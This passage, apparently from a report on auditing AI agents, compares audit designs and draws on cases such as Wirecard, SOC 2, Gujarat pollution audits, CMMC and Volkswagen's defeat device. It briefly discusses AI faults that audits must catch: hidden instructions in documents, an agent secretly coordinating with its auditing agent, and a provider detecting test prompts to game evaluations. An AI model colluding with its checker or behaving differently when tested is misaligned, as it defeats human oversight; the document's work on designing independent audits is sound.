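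An auditor can reach grade 3 by combining models from several vendors or by using fixed rules that anyone can rerun. For example, a short program that matches every delivery in the mail gateway's log to a grant uses no model. A check that a person repeats by hand also counts as grade 3. Programs and manual checks can still be wrong. A program that reads the log through the agent's own connector will miss whatever the connector dropped. Its author may have misread the approval policy in the same way as the person who configured the agent. The program also finds only what its author wrote it to find.

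The overall grade is the lowest of the three, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call the *weakest-link* rule. Someone who wants an undeserved clean opinion only needs to exploit one weakness. An auditor under the operator's control may sign anything, a checker with the agent's blind spots won't notice the fault, and altered records can support any story. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get an overall grade of 0 if it used the agent's model to check the agent's own account of events.

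### Four audits compared

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders. They consider four faults: a supplier's note with a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an auditing agent. The table gives the probability that an audit would catch and report each fault if the agent missed it. The grades are for control, components and evidence, in that order.

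| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit with the agent's model and the provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm with the agent's model and witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team with different components and attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |

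These figures follow from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits. Self-attestation gets zero because they set the model to give no credit to a party that reports on itself and to exclude the agent's own account as evidence. The zeros follow from these two assumptions, so they do not show that self-attestation finds nothing.

In the worst case, the internal audit finds nothing, because the provider's logs would show no trace of rewriting or secret coordination. A better model or a more diligent team would not change this, because the problem is weak evidence.

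The more surprising result is in the last two rows, where the outside firm, in its worst case, catches and reports 8.9% of missed faults, and the internal team 51.6%. The outside firm is more likely to report what it finds (an assumed probability of 0.9 against 0.6), but it finds far less. The internal team's better evidence makes no difference for these four faults. By these figures, an operator with a limited budget would do better to give its own auditors different tools than to hire an outside firm that uses the agent's model.

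That advice depends on two assumptions. The first is that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. A team whose managers want a clean report may report less, but the figure would have to fall to about 10% before the outside firm did as well. The evidence on how appointment and payment affect auditors therefore matters, but it would have to show severe underreporting to put the outside firm ahead.

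The 90% common-cause share is more doubtful. If it were 46%, the figure Ghanem and Al-Bander use for a checker from a different vendor, the outside firm's worst case would be 45.8%, close to the internal team's. Nobody has measured the share for two copies of one model that audit an agent. GPT-5 was able to recognise its own faulty code, which suggests that the share can be well below 90% for some tasks. The 90% figure seems much more plausible for a hidden instruction that works on every copy of a model.

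Ghanem and Al-Bander tested how sensitive their results are to their assumptions. The internal audit's 5.9% ranges from 2.0 to 15.7% when the common-cause share varies between 80 and 95% and the chance of reporting varies between 0.4 and 0.8. If fixed rules don't help against hidden instructions and secret coordination, the internal team's 51.6% falls to 30.6%, and its advantage over the outside firm shrinks from sixfold to about three and a half times.

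The model also leaves out faults that human auditors find themselves. A human team affects the result only through its chance of reporting what the checker caught, so the 5.9% is not an estimate for a department whose staff also read the invoices. The model leaves out false alarms too, so a checker that flagged every invoice would score perfectly.

### What the overall grade can hide

The weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest of the three grades, isn't the most accurate way to combine them. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several rules against the worst-case result for all 64 possible combinations. Averaging the grades overstated an audit's strength in 92.2% of cases, the weakest-link rule in 26.6%, and multiplying the grades in 15.6%. Multiplying also ranked the audits slightly better than the weakest-link rule, but it understated their strength more often, in 34.4% of cases against 23.4%.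 Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the weakest-link rule partly because it is easy to read and shows which part needs fixing.

The overall grade can also rank audits in the wrong order. An auditor appointed by a regulator, with different components but only the provider's logs, gets an overall grade of 1. In its worst case it finds nothing, because an operator can rewrite those logs. The outside firm with the agent's model gets an overall grade of 0 but has a worst case of 8.9%. Among all pairs of combinations with different overall grades, the combination with the higher grade had a better worst case in 70.5% of pairs, the same worst case in 24.2% and a worse one in 5.4%.

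Fixed minimum grades have the same problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on each part for high-risk uses, which gives a worst case of 45.8%. The internal team with different components would fail that test because of its reporting line, even though its figure in the model is higher, at 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, and they consider their own minimums provisional until someone has measured how audits perform.

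They outline a way to do that, in which researchers would plant known faults in test agents and have checkers at each level of component sharing audit them. Because the researchers would know where every fault was, they could count how often the agent and the checker missed the same one. Counting how often the two agree in ordinary use can't provide this number, because a fault that both missed looks the same as no fault.

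## How financial auditors get evidence from outside the company

Financial auditors have always had to judge companies largely from records that the companies themselves wrote. But when a company says it has €40 million in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank, which keeps its own record of the money.

### How auditors rank evidence

Many countries base their audit rules on the International Standards on Auditing, of which ISA 500 covers evidence. The British regulator's version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)*, contains five generalisations about which evidence is more reliable. The table lists them with examples from the document agent's emails.

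| More reliable | Less reliable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From an independent source outside the company | From inside the company | The recipient's mail server, rather than the agent's log |
| Internal, with effective controls over how the company makes and keeps it | Internal, with weak controls | A log that the agent cannot edit, rather than one that it can |
| Obtained directly by the auditor | Obtained indirectly or by inference | A log that the auditor exports, rather than a file that the firm sends |
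| In writing | Spoken | An approval written at the time, rather than a manager's memory of it |
| An original | A copy or a converted file | The log itself, rather than a screenshot of it |

The FRC warns of important exceptions. For instance, an outside source may not know the facts, and an expert the company hired may not be objective. The American list, in the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, is much the same but leaves out the preference for written evidence over spoken. Both standards also caution that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. More lines from a log would do little to reassure an auditor who suspects the operator of editing it.

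Asking people questions is one of the weaker ways to get audit evidence. Under AS 1105, answers from the company's staff are never enough by themselves to support a conclusion that a control works. A *control* is any procedure meant to prevent or catch a problem, such as the approval step for emails. Similarly, someone who asks the document agent whether a person approved the email of 6 March should look for other evidence, whatever the agent replies.

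A document from a reliable source can become unreliable if it reaches the auditor through the client. For example, a client could alter a bank statement before forwarding it. The PCAOB (2025) has tightened its rules on such documents for financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. If a company passes on electronic information from an outsider, the auditor must find out where it came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should have prevented changes. The same doubt would arise if an AI agent's operator handed over the model provider's copies of the agent's calls. The auditor could avoid it by getting the copies directly from the provider.

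An auditor who doubts a bank letter will usually learn more by asking the bank than by examining the letter more closely. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, although they must do more work if something suggests a forgery. This expectation seems realistic, given how many altered agent records the readers missed in the experiments by Dai and colleagues.

### A bank confirmation, step by step

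A *confirmation* is a written answer that a third party sends directly to the auditor. The American rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The international standard is ISA 505, and the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505 External Confirmations* (2011) is New Zealand's version of it. For the company with €40 million, the process would go roughly as follows:

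1. The auditor chooses the account and decides what to ask. The request can state the balance and ask the bank to agree, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form is better evidence, because a busy clerk may agree to a figure without looking it up, but fewer recipients reply to one.
2. The auditor chooses whom to ask. This should be someone at the bank who knows about the account and has no reason to mislead. The auditor also checks that the address is genuine.
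3. The client authorises the bank to answer, since many banks will not discuss an account without permission. If the client refuses to let the auditor write, the auditor must ask why and look for evidence that the reason is valid. An unreasonable refusal may be a sign of fraud.
4. The auditor sends the request directly to the bank.
5. The bank replies directly to the auditor. If it sends the reply to the client by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to send it again. Under AS 2310, a reply that never arrives directly counts as no reply.
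6. The auditor looks for signs of interference, such as a reply from a different address, a missing signature or no copy of the original request. A telephone call to the bank can settle whether it sent an emailed reply.
7. The auditor compares the bank's figure with the company's and investigates any difference.

If the client controlled any of the middle steps, it could defeat the procedure. A client that supplies the address can direct the request to an accomplice, who will falsely confirm a balance of €40 million. If the client posts the letter, it can send a different one, and if it receives the reply, it can change the figure. In each case the auditor's file would contain evidence that looks independent but came from the client.

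Auditors have often neglected this. A notice from the SEC, the American securities regulator, explains that the old standard was replaced partly because of enforcement cases in which auditors had failed to keep control of their confirmations. Another reason was the growth of online services that carry requests and replies. Some banks and other firms answer only through one particular service, as The Trusted Professional, a New York accountants' publication, reported in 2022. Under AS 2310, an auditor who uses such a service must check that its safeguards against interception work. The auditor must also find out whether the client could override those safeguards, for example because it owns part of the service, and must not use the service if so.

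When no reply comes, the auditor looks for other evidence. For cash, the auditor might view the balance on the bank's own secure website. The FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) adds the option of visiting the bank with the client's managers. It also bans *negative confirmations* in British audits. In these, the auditor asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, and so counts silence as agreement, even though the recipient may never have opened the letter.

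The American standard is stricter about cash than about money that customers owe. If experience shows that customers do not answer confirmation requests, the auditor may instead use documents from outside parties in the company's files, such as shipping papers. The standard makes no such exception for cash held by a third party, so the auditor must either confirm it with the third party or directly access that party's information.

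A confirmation covers only what the auditor asked about. A bank's confirmation of one balance does not rule out a loan secured on the same money, so under AS 2310, auditors should consider asking about loans and guarantees too. Similarly, the FRC notes that direct access through a software interface may provide evidence that a figure is accurate but not that the information is complete.

The IAASB, the board that writes the international rules, is revising them too. Its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) lists a revised ISA 500, open for comment until 15 December 2026, and a draft revision of ISA 505, which the board is due to review the same month. The IAASB says its proposals on evidence would strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable.

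### How the missing Wirecard money went unnoticed

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the country's main share index, in 2018. It said that partner companies in Asia and the Middle East processed card payments for it, and that a trustee kept the proceeds in bank accounts on its behalf. By June 2020 it claimed that these accounts held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets.

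EY had given Wirecard clean audit opinions for about a decade. In June 2020 the Financial Times, citing people with first-hand knowledge, reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not checked directly with OCBC, a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee acting for it. This material was not independent of the company under audit, though a screenshot of a bank account may look like outside evidence.

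KPMG, which Wirecard had hired for a special investigation, reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business's revenues for 2016 to 2018 were real. Zhao and colleagues would call the claim that they were real undecidable. By then Wirecard was saying the money was at two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. In June both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents showing it had accounts there were false. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not obtain enough evidence for the €1.9 billion. Four days later it said the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

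In April 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks.

EY called the affair an elaborate fraud involving parties around the world, and this defence has some merit. The Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended a junior manager whose signature appeared on one of the false documents. If an auditor had sent a perfectly controlled request to a bank employee who was in on the fraud, the employee could have sent a false written reply directly to the auditor. The auditor therefore has to choose whom to ask at the bank as well as how to send the request. A visit to the bank has the same weakness if the client's managers arrange whom the auditor meets. But this defence does not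 explain the Singapore account, because nobody had asked the bank about it, according to the newspaper.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

A customer of a software company can't usually send in its own auditors, so it relies on a report that the company commissioned. The most common type is SOC 2, an attestation report devised by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Chio (2026) writes in *The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that purchasing teams demand the report and tend to stop asking questions once they have it. Chio runs a company in the same market, but the observation is plausible because few buyers have time to read a long technical report from every supplier.

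The company's management first describes the system and its controls, and asserts in writing that the controls meet a set of published criteria. An outside accounting firm, the *service auditor*, then tests the controls and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers only whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

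Management chooses which system and period the report covers. Security is the only compulsory category, and management decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or *processing integrity* (whether the system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised). After the period ends, the company may give customers a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since. The company signs this letter itself, so customers are again relying on self-attestation for the months it covers.

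The report may also leave suppliers' controls untested. Suppose a company hosts AI agents on rented cloud servers and uses another company's model. Its report can *carve out* both suppliers, which means that it names their services and the controls they are supposed to have, but the service auditor doesn't test those controls. A customer who cares about them needs both suppliers' own reports, each of which may carve out other suppliers. Alternatively, the auditor can test a supplier's controls as well, but only if the supplier cooperates.

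For a client of the firm with the document agent, a Type 2 report on the hosting company might help as follows.

| The client's question | What the report could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who could change the agent's settings? | Whether access controls worked in the cases tested | Whether an authorised person made a bad change |
| Did the host keep logs? | Whether logging was switched on and someone reviewed the logs | Whether a particular email is missing |
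| Did a person approve each outside email? | Results for a sample, if the approval step is one of the controls described | Emails outside the sample, and everything if the step is not described |
| Did a new model version behave differently? | Whether someone tested and approved the update | How the agent behaved afterwards |
| What did the model provider do with the documents? | Whether the host reviewed the provider's own report | The provider's actual handling, if the report carves it out |

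The report could therefore be accurate and favourable even though the agent had emailed a client's papers to the press. SOC 2 addresses real risks to an agent's customers, such as stolen passwords and careless administrators, but it was not designed to judge whether each action by an authorised program was proper. A host could offer more by including its approval controls in the description and adding processing integrity, and the auditor would then have to test them.

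International rules for such reports may also change. The IAASB is gathering information on assurance about service companies' controls and on "one-to-many reports", and recommendations are due in December 2026.

### The allegations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is worth much less if the service auditor merely signs what the company's software has prepared. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower, writing as "DeepDelver", made an accusation of this kind against Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining compliance reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the whistleblower's allegations that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and that controls were marked effective although evidence for access reviews, logging or incident-response tests was missing. If the claims are accurate, hundreds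 of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real tests.

Delve denies the allegations. It told critics that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also denies supplying ready-made evidence and says the materials were standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the clients that announced they were moving to rival platforms. The start-up investor Y Combinator has since ended its relationship with Delve, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting.

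None of this proves the allegations, and similar wording in two reports could well come from a template. But if, as Delve replied, the auditors are responsible for the opinions, then the reports are only as good as the auditors' own tests. A customer would need to know whether an auditor examined the original systems or a folder of evidence assembled by the vendor's software, and can't tell this from a signature.

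### Proof of reserves and other narrow reports

An honest report can also mislead readers who think it covers more than it does. When customers worried that cryptocurrency exchanges might no longer have their money, several exchanges published "proof of reserves" reports. CoinDesk's *Crypto Sector’s Reserve Reports Can’t Be Trusted, Says U.S. Audit Watchdog* (2023) mentions Kraken's report that it held $19 billion in bitcoin and ether, and data from Crypto.com indicating that client assets were backed one-to-one.

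In *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), staff at the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, warned that proof-of-reserve reports are not audits, even when an audit firm writes them, and that they provide no meaningful assurance to investors. Such a report checks certain assets at one moment. It probably does not cover what the exchange owes or whether it borrowed the assets.

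Suppose an exchange owes its customers $10 billion but has only $6 billion in coins. It borrows another $4 billion in coins for a day, and an accounting firm correctly confirms that it holds $10 billion. The next day the exchange repays the loan and is again $4 billion short of what it owes. Better cryptography would not prevent this, because the exchange did control the coins when the firm checked.

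Some of these reports cover agreed-upon procedures, for which the exchange's management decides what the accountant will do, whether to publish the results, and in how much detail. The SEC has cautioned investors about labels such as "GAAP audit" and "Valuation Audit", and about companies that boast of "successful" audits, because these reports do not replace an audit under the official standards.

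An agent's operator could commission an equally narrow check. An accountant might confirm that on 31 March the agent's log passed its integrity check and the approval step was switched on. Both findings could be true even if someone had switched the step off for most of the month, and a reader who saw only a headline such as "independently audited agent" would not know that the accountant had confirmed the step was on for only one day.

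### Where the comparison with agents is weak

Confirmation works well for cash because a bank needs its own record of what it owes each depositor, and would keep one even if nobody audited the depositor. A balance also reflects every payment in and out, so an auditor can test a year of entries with one letter to the bank. If a company leaves a €2 million payment out of its books, its balance will differ from the bank's by €2 million, unless another error cancels the difference.

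No single figure sums up an agent's conduct. The database activity counters that Doğru describes come closest, but they don't show what the agent requested or whether it should have made the request.

Some agents leave good records with outsiders. If an agent pays invoices, its operator's bank has a list of the payments, and the auditor can use the ordinary confirmation procedure. If it buys goods, the suppliers have records of the orders. A model provider that charges by the amount of text processed has its own reason to count the calls, so it is somewhat like a bank, provided it isn't also the operator.

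Emails are harder to confirm with outside parties than payments. The recipient's mail server may hold a copy, but a recipient such as a newspaper has no duty to answer an auditor, and many newspapers would refuse in order to protect a source. A company's bank can also list all the payments from an account, whereas an auditor checking emails can write only to the recipients it knows about. If an email is missing from every log available to the auditor, the auditor has no address to write to.

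Many other actions leave no trace outside the operator's systems. The document agent might read a confidential file it did not need, leave a warning out of a summary or overwrite a draft. ISA 505 deals with cases in which the auditor needs an outside reply because the information is available only outside the company. No outside party has information about these agent actions, so the auditor has to use weaker methods.

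One method is to watch the agent at work. The PCAOB notes that observation is evidence only for the time it takes place, and that being observed may change how people carry out a process. An operator could likewise run the agent more carefully while the auditor is there. Another method is *reperformance*, which means independently repeating the procedure. This suits a bank reconciliation, since the same figures give the same total each time. A language model can respond differently to the same request, so rerunning the March tasks would provide evidence of what the agent tends to do but could not establish what it did in March.

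## Who appoints and pays the checker, and how self-certification has fared

An auditor with good evidence must also be willing to report it, which is harder if the audited company can hire someone else next year. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Researchers can rarely measure how much this arrangement affects audits, because they would need to know what the auditor should have reported. In one field experiment on industrial pollution in India, researchers had that information.

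### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of these plants hire and pay a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The High Court of Gujarat, which set up the system, included safeguards that look strict. The regulator recertifies each audit team every two years, a team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator can also strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

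Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing all the samples would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

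The researchers and the regulator randomly chose 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and changed the rules for them. The other 240 stayed under the usual system. The trial covered audits in 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | Whatever the two agreed, on average about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
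| Who re-checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% again without warning |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the usual system, where the auditors did not expect a check. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both sets of rules.

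The clearest results were for fine particles from boiler chimneys, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the colleges found only 41% within it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

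Across all the pollutants, the estimates were as follows.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors reported roughly 35% of breaches under the usual system and 86% under the new rules. Ghanem and Al-Bander, in their model of AI audits, assume that an outside firm paid by the audited party reports 90% of the faults it catches. Given the 35% in Gujarat, that seems optimistic for a market where clients can shop for a lenient auditor and nobody checks the result. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because some Gujarat auditors never took the readings and so caught nothing.

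Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both the old and the new rules. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. The data therefore do not support the explanation that better auditors joined the new scheme while worse ones stayed under the old one.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of that gap comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

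The regulator's use of penalties probably explains this pattern, because an accurate report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if a serious penalty was likely to follow. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings just above the limit.

### Why payment alone cannot take the credit

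The Gujarat experiment measured the combined effect of several changes, so it cannot show how much of that effect came from ending polluters' payments to their auditors. The new rules changed how auditors were chosen, the source and size of their fee, and the re-checks all at once, and added a bonus for accuracy in the second year. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone.

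If a central fund had paid the auditors but the plants had still chosen them, a firm known for leniency would have kept winning business. If the researchers had assigned auditors without re-checking their work, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and invented the readings, or taken a bribe from the plant. With re-checks but no assignment, auditors would still have had a reason to please the plants that might rehire them.

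There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. Audit firms that had recently had a reading re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the usual system, perhaps because they realised the colleges might visit those plants too. The researchers did not randomise either comparison, so other causes are possible. No comparison isolates the effect of the central fund, so the Gujarat study is not evidence that routing an AI auditor's fee through a foundation would work alone.

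The results may also depend on the setting. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, and the trial lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues accept that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and changing how auditors are paid can't correct reports that plants don't submit.

It is also easier to re-check a plant's emissions than an AI agent's actions. A plant will probably emit much the same smoke ten days later, so a second visit can test the first. A re-checker can't go back and observe an agent sending an email, so they would need a record of it written by a second party.

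### The rules for auditors after Enron

Financial audit went through its own reform after the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, take the case as proof that an auditor who depends on a client's money will look the other way. Nobody can be sure what Andersen's partners would have done for a smaller fee, but Congress acted on much the same view in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. For companies listed in the United States, the act changed four things:

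- *Appointment.* A committee of directors who take no other fees from the company, called the audit committee, hires the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. Before, the managers whose accounts were under audit often did this in practice.
- *Consulting.* An auditor may not keep an audit client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. It may still sell some other services, such as tax advice, if the audit committee approves them in advance.
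- *Rotation.* The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over after five years.
- *Inspection.* A new board, the PCAOB, inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year and the rest at least every three years. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for most of its work.

The client still pays for the audit. The audit committee does separate the auditor from the finance director, but its members sit on the company's board and may not welcome bad news either. Audit partners must rotate but firms need not, so a firm can keep the same client for decades. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms, but Congress did not adopt the idea, as Duflo and colleagues note. The United Kingdom does require listed companies to change firms.

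Changing firms may not have been enough. Gujarat's usual system already required plants to change auditors after three years, and the reports were still unreliable. If every firm is competing for the next client, the new auditor has the same reason to be lenient as the old one.

Inspection is the post-Enron rule closest to the Gujarat package. The engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again, whereas PCAOB inspectors mostly review the audit firm's files to see whether it did enough work to support its opinion. They can discover that an auditor never wrote to the bank, but they do not normally contact it themselves.

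In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where a reform had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. They cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rate the credit of the same companies. The companies pay one agency, and investors pay the other. The gap between their ratings was larger where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. This is evidence, though not from an experiment, that money from the rated party affects ratings even in a heavily scrutinised American market.

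### Defence contractors that graded themselves

American defence contractors had no outside assessor for most of the past decade. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO. Many hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required those companies to meet 110 security standards, such as having staff log in with more than a password.

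A contractor scores itself by starting at 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for each requirement it has not met, so a very insecure company can score far below zero. It enters the result in a Department of Defense database. The department's *NIST Requirement Notice* sets out three levels of assessment, each with its own level of confidence. Self-assessment is the lowest, and the department's contracting rules give its results "low" confidence because the contractor generated the score itself.

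In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program* reports that John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which assesses contractors for the government, later said that only 25% of the companies it had assessed over several years complied. Unlike the Gujarat figure, this does not measure false reporting, because Ellis did not say how the companies had scored themselves. The agency may also have chosen to assess companies it was worried about.

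Some false scores have been discovered. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* describes a contractor that kept a positive score in the database while its own records showed a score of −142. The contractor corrected the score three months after a Department of Justice subpoena and paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

Yet the typical contractor admits to serious gaps when reporting its own score. *CMMC's paradox* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports a 2026 survey in which contractors gave an average score of +51, up from +33 the year before. Over the same year, the share who were confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%, according to *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026). CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services to contractors and so had an interest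 in results that would worry them. Confidence may also have fallen simply because companies preparing for an outside assessment had begun to look harder at their own systems.

The outside assessment was to come from the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, or CMMC, which the Pentagon set up in 2020 and simplified in 2024. It has three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Who assesses |
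|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | An accredited outside organisation if the information is defence-related, otherwise the contractor; every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. Contractors began the self-assessments under CMMC in November 2025, and the outside assessments at level 2 were due to become a condition of contracts on 10 November 2026. But the Pentagon suspended that second phase on 13 July 2026 and kept the self-assessments, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages"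 of assessors, which were driving small businesses out of defence work.

The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many presumably came from companies that would otherwise have had to pay for an assessment. For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and government-led evaluations. In late October, its task force on the programme outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

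The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the outside assessors, told the Pentagon that self-assessment had been tried and had failed. Its position depends on outside assessment, so the claim should be discounted somewhat. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive because it is unflattering. It had to meet the same 110 requirements, and its self-assessments turned out to be less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It thinks one reason is that technical staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be admitting to poor work, so a company's leaders can sign a false statement believing it is true.

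Outside assessment under CMMC would not have removed the incentive that distorted audits in Gujarat, because a contractor finds its assessor in an online marketplace and hires it under a private agreement. Accreditation limits who may compete for the work, but a Pentagon audit found lapses in accreditation as well. In some cases nobody had formally confirmed that an assessment team had the required certified assessor and quality lead, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*, an article from the law firm Wiley.

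### How Volkswagen's cars passed the official test

Volkswagen built cars that detected when they were being tested, so it did not need a lenient auditor to pass. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer measures the car's emissions itself and sends the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which retests some models. Both follow the same published procedure, running the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds.

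From the 2009 model year, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars checked for signs of this procedure, including the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. If the signs matched, the software ran the full emission controls. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted far more than the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap in 2013 with instruments that fit in a car boot. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned them to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads in California. The council expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The results, published in 2014, were as follows.

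| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, as a multiple of the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | Generally 1 or less, except on a hilly rural route |

The BMW shows that the limit was achievable on the road and that the instruments did not simply read high. The researchers also put both Volkswagens through the official test on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, and both passed. The laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, had its own equipment and had no reason to be lenient. Its result was still misleading because Volkswagen knew in advance what the test would look like.

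The researchers could show that the cars emitted too much, but not why. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults, and recalled the cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its diesels for the following year. The EPA then said emissions were up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

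The provider of an AI agent could cheat an evaluator in the same way. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that spots test prompts and sends them to a better model. An evaluator can make this harder by testing under normal conditions, as the researchers did in California. It could open an ordinary customer account, give the agent ordinary work at unannounced times and keep its own record of the results.

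### The case for self-certification

These failures are only part of self-certification's record, because many products go on sale with only the maker's own assurance that they meet the rules. In the European Union, the manufacturer of a simple wheelchair can test it and sign a declaration that it complies, but the maker of a pacemaker needs an outside body's approval. American car makers certify their own cars to federal standards for brakes and crash protection, and no government official approves a new model's crash safety before it goes on sale.

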